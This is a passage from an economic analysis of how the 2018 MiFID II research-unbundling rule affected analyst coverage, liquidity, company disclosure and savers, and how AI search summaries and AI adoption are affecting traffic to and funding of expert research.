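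After the rule, share prices responded more strongly to what analysts published. Fang and colleagues found that the average price move in the two days after a recommendation on a European company rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from about 2.8% before the rule. The estimated effect of the rule was no longer significant when they compared European recommendations with a matched North American sample. Lang and colleagues found that prices also moved more after earnings forecasts, and that the increase was greatest for forecasts with the most supporting detail, which is some evidence that the detail was useful.

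A larger reaction can also result from having fewer analysts. If twelve analysts used to write about a company and nine do now, each of the nine may move the price more without having improved. Klement, in an investment newsletter, describes a study by Falko Fecht and colleagues that gives reason to take this possibility seriously. The study matched the recommendations of analysts at German banks and brokers with the German central bank's data. Clients reacted more strongly to their own bank's recommendations after the rule, which Klement attributes to their having lost access to other brokers' research.

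The same study found that German banks had become more likely to recommend shares they were selling. On average, banks' trades still matched their advice, and more closely than before, but a client who reads only one bank's research would struggle to spot the exceptions. Earnings forecasts became somewhat more accurate in Germany too, though Klement points out that this could be due to better quantitative tools or better incentives.

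Lang and colleagues concluded that analysts as a group gave the market less information after the rule. They measured the proportion of each quarter's share price movement that fell on days when an analyst revised a forecast. That proportion declined because the larger reaction to each forecast did not make up for the smaller number of forecasts. Forecasts that came with a recommendation contributed more than before, but they were only about 11% of the total.

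### Who left

The studies appear to contradict each other on which analysts stopped publishing, a question that matters a great deal for the public. Guo and Mota ranked analysts by their average forecast error and found that the less accurate ones were more likely to drop out. In their 2019 draft, Fang and colleagues also found that analysts who dropped a European company had made larger errors over their careers than those who kept covering it, and had less experience both in the job and with that company.

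*MiFID II unbundling and sell-side analyst research* (Lang, Pinto and Sul, 2024) reports that accurate, experienced and senior analysts were more likely to leave the sell-side and move to the buy-side. The 2019 version of the paper had no evidence on departures.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as leaving. Fang and colleagues count an analyst as dropping coverage if she gives up the pump maker but keeps nine other companies, even though she still works for the same broker and publishes research. An analyst who resigns to join a pension fund has left the sell-side. Brokers could easily have assigned their weaker analysts to fewer companies while fund managers hired away some of the stronger ones.

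Both findings can hold even if all the studies count only people who stop publishing entirely. Suppose there are 100 analysts. The best 20 miss by an average of 4 cents, the middle 60 by 7 cents and the weakest 20 by 13 cents. Brokers dismiss eight of the weakest, and fund managers hire four of the best. The 12 who leave have an average error of 10 cents, against about 7.3 cents for the 88 who remain, so an economist who compares the two groups will conclude that the less accurate analysts left. An economist who looks up where the leavers work now will find that all those hired by fund managers came from the top group. The average error of published forecasts falls slightly, from 7.6 cents to about 7.3, but a fifth of the best forecasters have stopped publishing.

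Lang and colleagues' finding would contradict Guo and Mota's if it meant that accurate analysts were more likely than inaccurate ones to leave overall, but it covers only those who left for the buy-side. It does mean that competition is an incomplete explanation. Guo and Mota describe a market that pushes out its worst analysts, as one would hope when customers start paying. If that market also loses some of its best analysts to its own customers, the gain in average quality overstates how much the public has benefited.

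This is hard to settle with the available data. Besides removing UBS's individual estimates, the owner of I/B/E/S announced in September 2018 that it would hide the names of 88 contributing brokers and their analysts, as Fang and colleagues note. An analyst whose name disappears from a database may look like one who has quit. UBS is a large bank, and its analysts were presumably not among the worst, so a careless count could easily include good analysts among those who quit. A count that follows people to their new employers is less prone to this error.

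### Work that only one employer reads

Fang and colleagues could not trace where the analysts went, but they found signs that fund managers were doing more of their own research. Between June 2017 and April 2019, the number of buy-side analysts listed at European investment firms rose relative to the number at North American firms, though the estimate on the full sample is only marginally significant. The comparison excluded 263 firms that operated on both continents, which probably removed many of the largest employers.

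They also searched the transcripts of companies' annual earnings calls, in which executives take questions from analysts. Buy-side analysts rarely spoke on these calls before the rule. After it, their attendance at European companies' calls roughly doubled relative to North America, and those who attended asked roughly one more question each. The doubling starts from a very low level, and about half of the companies in the sample held no calls. Still, it fits with fund managers asking companies their own questions after they stopped paying brokers for answers.

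The rule gave asset managers a further reason to do research in-house. A manager had to show that outside research was useful to its clients, but Fang and colleagues point out that this requirement did not apply to research by the manager's own staff. In-house research also lets a manager trade on a finding before anyone else knows it.

Suppose the analyst who covers the pump maker takes a job with one of her 60 clients. She visits the same factory and builds the same financial model, and she may well be as accurate as before. But the other 59 clients can no longer read her work, her forecast is no longer in the consensus, and a journalist who wants to understand the pump market has one fewer person to call. If five of those clients each hire their own analyst to replace her, six people will be working out the same facts separately. Total spending on research into the pump maker could then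 be higher than before the rule, even though less of the research would be public.

Some of her work would still reach other investors through the share price, but they would learn much less from the price than from the report. If the price rose from €20 to €21.50, they could infer that somebody thinks well of the company, but not that its order book is full or that a competitor is about to close a plant. They also couldn't check her reasoning. An AI summary couldn't recover any of this, because there would no longer be a text to summarise.

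Nobody has measured total knowledge about European companies before and after 2018, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because fund managers have no reason to publish what their analysts think. The coverage figures probably overstate the loss to investors as a whole, because some still benefit from the analysts who moved. They are a better guide to the loss for people who depend on published work. The best evidence is that these people have somewhat fewer forecasts, that those forecasts are somewhat more accurate on average, and that some of the most experienced analysts no longer make them.

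### Early cuts and index funds

Difference-in-differences needs an earlier period unaffected by the rule, but brokers may have responded before the rule took effect. Lang and colleagues found that European coverage fell sharply in the last quarter of 2017, when the rule was already expected, and stayed low throughout 2018. American coverage did not change.

If brokers did cut early, the studies count some of the rule's effect as part of normal conditions and therefore underestimate it. The bias is small in quarterly data. If one of the 12 quarters before the rule already showed the full effect, an estimate of 10% should be about 11%. The bias could be larger in annual data. If the whole of 2017 already showed the full effect, a study with three years of earlier data would miss a third of it, and Fang and colleagues' estimate of 6.12% should be about 9%. That is an extreme case, since the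 quarterly figures show no fall before the autumn.

The timing is also good evidence that the rule, rather than Britain's vote to leave the EU, was responsible. The vote was in June 2016, and coverage showed no trend in the quarters that followed. Fang and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their main tests without British companies, and Lang and colleagues got similar results when they added British companies.

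Index funds, which were growing in these years, are a more awkward problem because they buy every share in an index and have little use for analysts' opinions. Neither Fang and colleagues nor the 2019 version of Lang and colleagues' paper adjusts for how much of a company index funds own. If these funds grew faster in Europe than in North America, some of the lost coverage would have disappeared without the rule. If they grew faster in North America, the studies understate the rule's effect.

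A gradual shift towards index funds is unlikely to explain most of a sudden fall in a single quarter, but it might explain some of the pattern across companies. Index funds hold mostly large companies, and Guo and Mota found that coverage fell among large companies. They take this as a sign that the research had been superfluous, but some managers may have stopped paying for research on large companies because they had stopped choosing among them.

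The largest limitation is that all three studies end by early 2019, about a year after the rule took effect. Analysts who had just lost half their clients could still have been using contacts and industry knowledge they had built under the old system. A shortage of trained successors would take years to appear, and companies told the FCA in its review that they feared coverage and quality would worsen over time.

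### Falling commissions in China

Research has also lost income in China, without the separate prices that Europe introduced. Chinese brokers still earn most of their research income through trading commissions, as European brokers did before 2018. That income fell sharply in 2025, according to Securities Daily's *结构优化 AI赋能 券商研究业务加速转型* (2026), a newspaper report on figures from the Securities Association of China. Institutional clients paid 15.9 billion yuan in commissions that year, which made up 86% of research departments' income, and mutual fund companies paid the most.

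Research departments had 7,591 staff at the end of 2025, 3.7% fewer than a year earlier. During the year, 1,972 people left and 1,644 joined. The departments published 205,503 reports, down 11.5%. The number of registered analysts rose by 4.4% to 5,886, so the number of other staff, many of them presumably assistants, must have fallen by about a quarter, from roughly 2,240 to 1,705. Reports per registered analyst fell by about 15%.

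This resembles Europe on the surface, with fewer reports from people who are on average better qualified. The causes are harder to separate, because there is no comparison group and employment was falling across the Chinese securities industry. Over 70% of the research departments were also using AI in 2025, some of them for tasks that brokers usually give to juniors, such as gathering information, proofreading and transcribing meetings. AI may have replaced some of the assistants the departments could no longer afford. Other assistants may have registered as analysts during the year, which would lower the number of assistants and raise the number of analysts without anyone losing a job.

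## What the 2018 rule did to trading, prices and company disclosure

After 2018, fewer analysts published forecasts on European companies, and those who remained forecast somewhat better. Either change could affect people who never read research, because published forecasts influence how cheaply investors can trade shares and how quickly share prices reflect news. Economists who measured these effects got different results. They compared different groups of companies, and trading can become more expensive in some ways and easier in others.

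### How a missing analyst makes trading dearer

Suppose the pump maker's shares are equally likely to be worth €19 or €21. One trader in ten knows which, and the others buy or sell at random. Of every 20 customers who approach a dealer, the 18 uninformed ones split evenly, while the two informed ones both buy if the shares are worth €21 and both sell if they are worth €19. The dealer therefore meets 11 buyers when the news is good and nine when it is bad, so each buyer raises the probability of good news from 50% to 55%. The shares are worth €20.10 on average to a dealer who has just met a buyer, and €19.90 to one who has just met a seller. To break even, the dealer has to sell at €20.10 and buy at €19.90. Every customer pays this 20-cent gap, called the bid-ask spread, including the 18 who are uninformed.

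If an analyst publishes a report that narrows the range to between €19.50 and €20.50, the same arithmetic gives quotes of €20.05 and €19.95, and the spread halves to 10 cents. If she stops publishing, it returns to 20 cents. If a fund hires her, so that two traders in ten now know the answer while the public range goes back to €19 to €21, the spread becomes 40 cents. Analysts who move to the buy-side can make trading more expensive for others even if the total amount of research does not fall. The example leaves out competition between informed traders. When several funds know the same fact, they race to trade on it, and the price reflects it sooner.

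Fu and colleagues used three measures of liquidity, calculated for each share and month:

- The relative spread is the gap between the best buying and selling quotes, divided by their midpoint. Quotes of €19.95 and €20.05 give 0.5%.
- The Amihud ratio is the size of a day's price change divided by that day's trading volume, averaged over the month. If the price moves 2% on a day when €1 million of shares change hands, the ratio is 2% per million. A high ratio means that modest orders push the price a long way.
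- Roll's measure is √(−cov(r_t, r_{t−1})), where r_t is the return on day t. Without any news, the recorded price still bounces between €19.95, when a customer sells, and €20.05, when one buys. Rises therefore tend to follow falls, and in this case the measure comes out at half the spread.

A common test of price efficiency compares the variance of one-day price changes with the variance of two-day changes. If each day's news enters the price that day, daily changes are unrelated and the two-day variance is twice the one-day variance. If half of the news enters that day and the rest the next, the two-day variance is three times as large. Losing analysts could slow the price response to news in this way, because fewer people would be working out what the news means for profits.

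### Two markets in one city

Fu and colleagues followed 1,132 non-financial companies from 2015 to 2020, 567 on London's Main Market and 565 on AIM. Main Market coverage fell by about 12%, from 9.1 analysts per company to 8.0 in their introduction and from 9.6 to 8.4 in their summary statistics. AIM coverage rose by 6.3%, from 1.46 analysts per company to 1.55. The study covers three years under the rule, compared with about one in earlier studies of coverage. The Main Market decline grew over those three years, so the earlier studies may have caught only its beginning, although the growth of index funds over the same period may also have contributed.

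The average values before and after the rule moved as follows. For the three liquidity measures, an increase means that trading became harder.

| Measure | Main Market | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst coverage | Down 12% | Up 6% |
| Relative spread | Up 21% | Down 4% |
| Amihud ratio | Up 8% | Down 21% |
| Roll's measure | Up 30% | Up 12% |

After adjusting for company size, profitability, volatility and the state of the economy, Fu and colleagues found that, relative to the Main Market, AIM spreads fell by about 12%, the Amihud ratio by about 25% and Roll's measure by 3.5%. They describe this as AIM improving on all three measures, but the estimates show only how AIM changed relative to the Main Market. Roll's measure worsened in both markets, but by less on AIM. Roughly two-thirds of the gap in spreads came from the Main Market getting worse, whereas most of the gap in the Amihud ratio came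 from AIM getting better.

The comparison is informative because the companies share a country, a stock exchange and a rulebook on research payments, and all went through the Brexit negotiations. AIM differs in one requirement that bears directly on research, which is that every AIM company must retain a nominated adviser, a firm that guides it through admission to the market and the rules that apply afterwards. Of the 161 advisers in the sample, 115 published research on companies they advised, and about three-quarters of the companies used the same firm as adviser and broker.

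This arrangement resembles bundled payment in that the research does not depend on what fund managers will pay for it, because the adviser earns fees from the company and can publish research alongside that work. The number of analysts at adviser firms barely changed between 2015 and 2020, while other brokers covering AIM lost analysts. Between 2018 and 2020, 173 analysts moved from covering Main Market companies to covering AIM companies, and 76 moved in the opposite direction. The total number of analysts in the sample still fell by about 20% over the six years.

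Size alone does not explain the difference. Among companies worth less than £200 million, those on AIM gained about 0.7 analysts relative to those on the Main Market. AIM coverage rose by less than 0.1 analysts, so most of the gap must come from small Main Market companies losing analysts. If the rule had just pushed analysts from large companies to small ones, small Main Market companies should have gained some too.

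The most direct test of the adviser's role compares small companies covered only by their adviser's analyst with those that have no analyst. After 2018, the covered companies had much narrower spreads. Among companies with exactly one analyst, spreads were also narrower when the analyst worked for the company's adviser, but the difference was only about a sixth as large. Having any analyst therefore seems to matter more than having one with a close relationship to the company. These tests adjust for industry but not for lasting differences between companies, so the results may partly reflect advisers preferring to write about companies that investors already like to trade.

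Fu and colleagues also say that the advisers' research significantly improved forecasts, but the standard errors they report are too large to support this. The evidence that coverage increased and spreads narrowed is stronger.

Several other things could explain part of AIM's advantage:

- AIM gained very few analysts. An increase of 0.09 per company is about 50 extra pairings of an analyst with a company across the whole market, and 297 of the 565 companies had no analyst after the rule, against 289 before. It is hard to believe that this alone cut the Amihud ratio by a fifth.
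- AIM companies had an average market value of about £43 million before the rule, against £443 million on the Main Market. Investors' appetite for small shares can change for reasons unrelated to research.
- The period includes 2020, when the pandemic disrupted trading. The results held when Fu and colleagues used only 2016 to 2019, which weakens this explanation.
- The sample contains only companies that survived all six years.

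Fu and colleagues also matched AIM companies with similar ones on the Main Market. Matching roughly halved the estimated advantage in spreads and in the Amihud ratio, and eliminated it in Roll's measure. The matched sample has as many monthly observations as the unmatched one, which is unusual and makes it hard to tell how strict the matching was.

Because the rule covered both markets, Fu and colleagues avoid calling their method difference-in-differences.

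### Europe against America, and small companies against large

Fang and colleagues compared European companies with companies in the US and Canada, where the rule did not apply. Bid-ask spreads and the Amihud ratio both rose in Europe relative to North America, even when the comparison used matched companies, so European shares became somewhat harder to trade. Spreads were already wider in Europe before the rule, and the extra widening was about a seventh of that existing gap.

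Their estimates adjust for the number of analysts who follow each company and the number of investor conferences at which it presents, so the deterioration they report is what remains after allowing for lost coverage. It could reflect private research by fund managers, which raises the number of traders who know more than the dealer, or something unrelated to research. Fang and colleagues note that MiFID II introduced new rules on transaction reporting and high-frequency trading at the same time, and they do not blame unbundling alone.

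Economists at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, add the rules on tick sizes to that list. A tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change, and a larger tick can widen the spread whatever analysts do. Amzallag, Guagliano and Lo Passo (2021), in *MiFID II research unbundling*, compared 2,605 small and medium-sized companies with 3,122 large ones across the EU and Britain from 2015 to 2019. They counted a company as small or medium-sized if it had fewer than 250 employees and either total assets of at most €43 million or annual sales of at most €50 million.

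Coverage of small companies held steady, while large ones lost about one analyst each. Small companies were more likely than large ones to lose every analyst, but this was already true before 2018, and the rule did not widen the gap. The number of companies losing all coverage later rose, from about 140 in 2017 to about 270 in 2019. Small companies made up 55% of them in both years. Amzallag and colleagues suspect that contracts between brokers and clients delayed the effect, but they note that the number had been growing since 2012.

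The results on liquidity depend on the measure. Spreads widened for all companies after the rule, and more for small ones. The Amihud ratio did not change significantly for either group, and the share of each company's stock traded in a month rose, especially at small companies. Borrowing costs fell for all companies, though less for small ones. A rule on research payments is unlikely to have lowered borrowing costs across Europe, and whatever did may have affected trading as well.

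| Study | Companies compared | Period | Spread | Amihud ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | AIM against Main Market | 2015–2020 | Worse on Main Market, better on AIM | Worse on Main Market, better on AIM |
| Fang and colleagues | Europe against US and Canada | 2015 to February 2019 | Worse in Europe | Worse in Europe |
| Amzallag and colleagues | Small against large European companies | 2015–2019 | Worse for small companies | No significant difference |

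Differences in what the studies compare explain much of their disagreement. If the rule harmed small and large companies equally, Amzallag and colleagues would find no difference between them, while Fang and colleagues would find harm. Amzallag and colleagues also pool small companies from every market, so gains on AIM could offset losses at small companies elsewhere. All three studies found wider spreads in at least the groups where one would expect them, but spreads are also the measure most likely to be affected by the change in tick sizes that happened at the same time. The evidence on the Amihud ratio is more divided.

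Amzallag and colleagues found that companies with more published forecasts had narrower spreads, and that those that permanently lost all their analysts had higher Amihud ratios. Some of the causation could run the other way. Brokers used to earn their commissions on trading, so they had reason to cover shares that traded easily and drop the rest.

Professionals saw more harm from the rule than most of these estimates show. Fu and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by the Quoted Companies Alliance, which represents smaller listed companies, and the broker Peel Hunt. In it, 70% of institutional investors said the rule had harmed small British companies. Both sponsors had an interest in the answer, but investors may also have noticed harm that averages hide, since one company losing its only analyst hardly changes an average across hundreds.

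### Did prices become slower?

Wider spreads cost traders money, but the public has more at stake in whether prices are accurate. In a preliminary draft of *Regulation and stock market quality*, which used more than 2,000 European shares, Anselmi and Petrella (2020) reported that unbundling had harmed liquidity and price efficiency. The published version (Anselmi and Petrella, 2021) found no significant change in price efficiency, and Fu and colleagues cite it for finding no effect on liquidity. Anselmi and Petrella still found that analyst coverage had fallen, but they acknowledged that the growth of index funds might be responsible.

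The published result deserves more weight than the draft, which its authors labelled preliminary. The reversal also suggests that any effect was small enough to depend on how they measured it. Amzallag and colleagues quote figures from a version between the two. Companies worth more than €3.5 billion had 18 to 20 analysts each beforehand and lost about 1.55, while companies worth between €300 million and €1 billion had four or five and lost 0.22. Losing one or two of 20 analysts is unlikely to slow a share price's response to news much, because the rest read the same announcements on the same morning.

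Tests of the kind described above can also miss a loss of information. Suppose that before 2018 an analyst visited the pump maker's factory in March and reported that its order book was full. After 2018 nobody visits, so investors learn of the orders when the company reports in August. The price jumps in August and stays there. Because it does not drift and one day's change does not predict the next, the market passes the test in both years. But without the visit, the price is wrong for five months. It is less informative in Grossman and Stiglitz's sense, because it reflects less of what research could have revealed. A finding of no significant change in price efficiency is therefore good evidence that the market still absorbs published news promptly, but much weaker evidence that as many facts reach it.

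### Companies fill the gap themselves

Companies can replace some of the missing information with earnings guidance, a public forecast of their own profits. *The Effects of MiFID II on Voluntary Disclosure* (Kim, Park and Sul, 2025) reports that EU companies became significantly more likely to issue guidance after the rule took effect and issued it more often. The guidance also became more thorough, and share prices reacted more strongly to it.

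Differences between companies are the best evidence that lost research caused the increase in guidance. The increase was larger at companies whose analysts published less or whose analysts' reports reached fewer readers, and smaller at companies where research had improved. A general trend toward more guidance would not produce those differences. Kim, Park and Sul also found that the extra guidance eased the rule's harm to liquidity, so studies that find little harm to trading may be measuring the market after companies have offset some of the harm.

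American evidence from before the rule is consistent with this. In *Shaping Liquidity*, Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues (2013) studied companies that lost public information for reasons outside their control. The companies responded with more timely and informative guidance, which made their shares easier to trade. They seem to have done this partly to help retail investors, who have fewer other sources. In Britain, much of the work of adjusting to the rule fell to investor-relations staff, who deal with shareholders on a company's behalf. In *Disruption in the Market for Information*, Abhayawansa, Aleksanyan and Lee interviewed and surveyed these staff about how their work had changed.

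Unlike the research it replaces, guidance is free and reaches everyone at once, which helps people without a broker. Companies want people to know their guidance, so they lose nothing when a newspaper or an AI summary repeats it. This makes guidance one of the few kinds of financial information that easy copying does not threaten.

But the company is not an independent source. The pump maker knows its order book better than any analyst could, yet it chooses what to publish and when. It might forecast earnings of €1.50 per share and say nothing about a competitor's new factory that will take a fifth of its customers next year. An analyst who covered both companies would have mentioned the factory. Companies are under some pressure to forecast accurately, because missing a forecast embarrasses them within months. This pressure is strongest for next year's profit and weakest for the questions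 on which outsiders are most useful, such as whether the accounts are honest or the managers are any good.

Measures of liquidity cannot distinguish well-informed investors from equally misinformed ones. If everyone relies on the company's figure and nobody knows about the factory, the spread is narrow because no customer knows more than the dealer, even if the shares that trade at €20 are really worth €17. The finding that guidance restored some liquidity therefore shows that information became more evenly spread, but not that it became more accurate. The same caution applies in part to AIM, where the adviser who writes the research earns fees from the company.

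### What savers got out of it

The rule's main purpose was to protect the people whose money paid for research. Sweden separated research payments from trading commissions in 2016, two years before the rest of the EU, which allowed an early test. The Stockholm School of Economics' *MiFID II unbundling did not boost mutual fund investor returns* summarises a study in which Emelie Fröberg, Michael Halling and colleagues compared actively managed Swedish share funds with similar American funds from 2013 to 2018. They found no significant fall in commissions or management fees and no improvement in returns after costs. Investors also did not get better at picking funds once they could see the cost of research.

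This seems to conflict with the FCA's estimate that investors in British-managed portfolios saved £70 million in half a year. The difference may be due to who paid for the research. Swedish funds had to separate research payments and report them in their accounts, which showed savers the cost but didn't remove it. Most managers elsewhere began paying for research themselves in 2018, so savers no longer did.

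The finding on returns would also be hard to interpret if costs had fallen. In the earlier example, a broker received €10,000 for research on a €10 million trade, or 0.1%. Without that charge, a fund that trades shares equal to its whole value each year would gain 0.1% a year. Returns on share funds often differ by several percentage points in a year, so a gain that small could easily go unnoticed in a few years of data. The finding on commissions is more informative because the researchers could measure commissions directly.

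Savers also pay for wider spreads. If the spread on a share is 0.5%, buying €10 million of it costs about €25,000 more than it would at the midpoint price. Widening that spread by 21%, the average increase on the Main Market, adds about €5,000, which cancels half of the €10,000 saved on research. If the spread starts at about 1%, the same widening cancels the whole saving. This is an upper estimate of the rule's cost, since the 21% includes the effects of everything else that changed after 2018. It still suggests that savers gained most from unbundling on the shares of large companies, which have narrow spreads and had more analysts than they needed.

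## How AI summaries reach the income of experts

The 2018 rule reduced spending on research by requiring that fund managers be billed for it. AI summaries could also reduce spending, because a reader who is satisfied with the summary has no reason to open the original. A publisher funded by advertising loses money immediately, while one that sells subscriptions loses it later, when readers decide not to renew or ask for a lower price. Either may then dismiss experts, cover fewer subjects or publish less thorough work.

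The evidence gets weaker from visits to income to the number of analysts. Researchers have shown in a randomised experiment that summaries reduce visits. Evidence on income comes mostly from surveys, and the number of analysts has changed for several reasons at once.

### Fewer visits to the original

Google's AI Overviews are summaries on its results page that draw on other websites. To measure their effect on those websites, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks early in 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people and removed the overviews for 374. In both groups, over 95% noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but so many of them dropped out or got around it that their results are only suggestive.

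On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 visits to outside websites per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose overviews the extension had removed. The share of searches that led to no outside visit was 72% with overviews and 54% without. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no overview, so the difference doesn't come from one group being more inclined to click.

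Overviews appeared in about 42% of searches, and people who had them did not search more often. These figures imply that overviews cut total visits from Google to outside websites by about 16%. Nearly all of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, and those lower down had no effect.

Agarwal and Sen report in a later ProMarket article that people who clicked through to websites stayed about as long with overviews as without them, and left immediately about as often. These findings do not support Google's claim that the remaining visits are of higher quality. If overviews had put off only casual visitors, the remaining ones should have looked more engaged, so the lost visitors were probably much like the rest. People were also no more satisfied with their searches when they had overviews. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's terms, the share of reading that goes to an intermediary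 rose without a measurable gain to readers.

The participants were paid volunteers who browsed in Chrome on desktop computers, and the two-week study was too short for websites to respond. The visits went to every kind of site, including shops and encyclopedias, so the 38% is not an estimate for expert analysis. Analysis might lose less, because a reader who wants to check the reasoning needs the full text, or more, because a conclusion such as "the analyst expects sales to grow by 5%" fits easily into a summary.

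Observational data from 2025 are consistent with the experiment. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. This gap is unlikely to be mainly because overviews appear mostly on simple questions, where people would not have clicked on a result anyway. In the experiment, with the overviews removed, people clicked almost as often on the searches that would have triggered them (0.61) as on other searches (0.66).

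*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by the trade body Digital Content Next, in which the median premium publisher's visits from Google fell by 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. Overviews were rarer then, appearing in 18% of the searches in the observational data. If they reduced visits from those searches by 38%, total visits from Google would fall by about 7%, so overviews could account for most of the decline.

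### From visits to subscriptions

For a website that depends on advertising, fewer visits mean less income almost immediately. Subscriptions respond more slowly. Agarwal and Sen point out that visits are how publishers turn occasional readers into subscribers. Suppose a specialist site has 2,000 subscribers, 5% of whom cancel each month, and 100 search visitors sign up each month to replace them. If search visits and sign-ups both fall by 16%, the site will have about 1,850 subscribers after a year and will eventually settle at 1,680, so less than half of the loss will occur in the first year.

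Neither experiment on AI answers described in this section measured subscriptions, and the evidence from firms that sell expert research to businesses is limited to opinions. Content Catalyst, which sells software to such firms, asked 35 of their senior leaders about threats. According to AI Spectrum India, 54% (19 people) named cheap AI-powered research providers as the most significant threat, almost double the share a year earlier. The leaders worried less about rival analysts than about clients who use AI tools to do basic analysis themselves. They did not have to provide evidence that any client had left.

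AI can also draw readers away from experts who answer questions for free. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies as evidence that traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, declined significantly after ChatGPT appeared. When programmers ask a chatbot instead of posting a question, nobody writes a public answer for others to find later. This resembles the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which people add to general knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems.

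### Summaries that bring readers in

Summaries might also lead people to good work they would otherwise have missed. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its website in October and November 2024. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the behaviour of 37,561 readers who used the site's search box. All searched the same archive, but 10,922 also saw an AI answer above the results, with links to up to five articles.

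Readers who saw the answers read 18% less of the articles per search, but they searched 29% more often, so each of them read about 6% more in total (0.82 × 1.29 ≈ 1.06). The ten most popular topics also made up a smaller share of their reading, counting both articles and AI answers (36.7%, compared with 40.7% for other readers). Both results would be good for a newspaper's specialist on an obscure subject.

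These findings appear to conflict with those from Google, where summaries reduced reading and didn't lead people to search more. Most of the difference probably comes from who owns the page. People who search a newspaper's site have already chosen that newspaper, and each further question gives it another chance to show them an article. When people search on Google, Google gets that opportunity instead. Lee and colleagues make the same point and warn that outside services may keep the extra searches for themselves. They didn't measure revenue, so they can't say whether the additional reading covered the cost of the answers.

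This suggests that it matters to brokers whether the AI is on their own website or in a client's system. A broker with an AI assistant on its own research website is in the newspaper's position. It can see what clients ask and offer them a call with the analyst. A broker whose reports feed a client's own AI system is more like a website under an AI Overview, except that it can charge for the feed.

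Brokers may also have more to gain than newspapers, because clients leave so many reports unopened. If a fund manager asks about water infrastructure and her firm's model finds the pump report, the report gains a reader the analyst had not reached by email. This is the best argument for summaries in finance, and it is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it with an experiment like the newspaper's.

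### What professional investors read instead

For its *2026 Investor Survey* (2026), the consultancy Brunswick Group surveyed 100 American investors over two weeks ending on 4 December 2025, half at hedge funds and half at traditional asset managers. Of these, 46% agreed that they were more likely to skip companies' earnings calls, or the transcripts, and read an AI summary instead, and 44% said they trusted AI summaries of financial content as much as those written by the sell-side. With 100 respondents, either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

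The 46% figure is less alarming for analysts because an earnings call is the company's own account of its results, and skipping one doesn't mean an investor has stopped reading analysts. Analysts lose only if AI summaries also replace their notes about the calls, and many managers told the FCA they barely read such routine updates. Only 28% reported using AI in place of calls or transcripts, fewer than said they were likely to.

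The 44% figure is more relevant to income because it concerns a direct substitute for something brokers sell. But when Brunswick Group asked about sources for researching companies, 47% rated sell-side research as extremely or very important, compared with 24% for generative AI. An investor may trust a model to summarize a document as well as an analyst would and still want the analyst's opinion.

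Investors in McKinsey's 2026 survey, reported in *What a new investor survey reveals about consensus estimates*, said they rely less on sell-side research than they used to, but 54% still listed analysts' reports among their main sources. In the same survey, 47% used generative AI often or consistently when examining an investment. In a survey by the Center for Audit Quality in the US, 40% of institutional investors said AI had a limited role or none in their decisions.

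Asset managers also want to run AI on the research they buy, and brokers' contracts often stand in the way. Substantive Research (2026), which compares research prices for investors, surveyed 35 of the largest global asset managers together with Aiera, a company that delivers research content to AI systems. It found that:

- 77% had made a generative AI platform available across the whole firm.
- 77% said that broker research was the most valuable material to receive as a machine-readable feed, ahead of earnings transcripts (57%) and market data (42%).
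- 69% named licensing restrictions as a barrier to such feeds, more than named any other obstacle. Compliance and access rights came next, at 54%.

Both sponsors profit if brokers and managers agree to trade such feeds, so there is some reason to be cautious about the enthusiasm but little reason to doubt the obstacle. The managers' ranking also shows that they find a model more useful with broker research than without it. To that extent, AI increases demand for research instead of replacing it.

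Brokers and managers disagree about who should benefit from the use of AI on broker research. Mike Carrodus, chief executive of Substantive Research, told The TRADE in *Buy-side GenAI adoption hindered by broker research licensing restrictions despite 77% uptake* that managers under budget pressure do not want to pay extra for feeds. They expect brokers to give in, because a broker whose research is missing from a client's AI system may be forgotten. Many brokers are unwilling to do so after years in which MiFID II held research prices down. This licensing dispute therefore delays adoption, and the eventual price will determine whether AI use raises or lowers analysts' income.

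### Budgets, jobs and automated coverage

Asset managers' research budgets are roughly flat, which suggests that brokers are not yet losing many clients to AI. Jakubowski (2026), in *Buy-side research budgets flatline as AI spending rises 40%*, reports figures from Substantive Research showing that global budgets grew by 0.4% in the first half of 2026. A year earlier, they had shrunk by 0.2%, according to The TRADE's *Buy-side AUM growth not equating to higher research budgets, report reveals*. After inflation, both figures amount to a small decline, far smaller than the 20% to 30% that managers cut after the 2018 rule. AI may still have absorbed money that would otherwise have gone to research, but the budgets alone are not enough to tell, because nobody knows how much they would have grown without it.

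The number of analysts has changed more than the budgets have. Substantive Research's *Benchmarking Analyst Quality In An AI-Driven Research Market* (2026) reports that 736 mid-level analysts left the market between 2023 and 2026. Brokers kept their senior analysts and the juniors who support them. They may have done so because a senior analyst with AI tools can do much of what used to take a larger team. But they may also have wanted to cut costs without losing the analysts their clients ask for, especially early in the period, when AI tools were still new.

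A few employers have themselves linked job cuts to AI. *A bank appears to have fired 30%+ of its London equity research* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the German private bank Berenberg dismissed about 30 of roughly 100 equity research staff in early November 2026. Its spokesperson said the bank was adjusting its teams as it built AI into research. Employers have a reason to prefer this explanation, since adopting new technology sounds better than having clients who are paying less. Other employers have expanded. In Euromoney's *Is the brain drain over?*, the investment bank Jefferies says its equity research staff grew by 34% over four years, with dozens of senior hires.

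Brokers' research departments in China have shrunk while adopting AI, which makes it easy to blame AI for cuts that had other main causes. *卖方研究，进入"半价时代"* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, attributes the cuts mainly to a reform that lowered mutual fund fees and to a decline in commissions. It reports that institutional clients' commissions fell 36%, from 24.9 billion yuan in 2023 to 15.9 billion in 2025. A loss of that size would have led to cuts even without language models.

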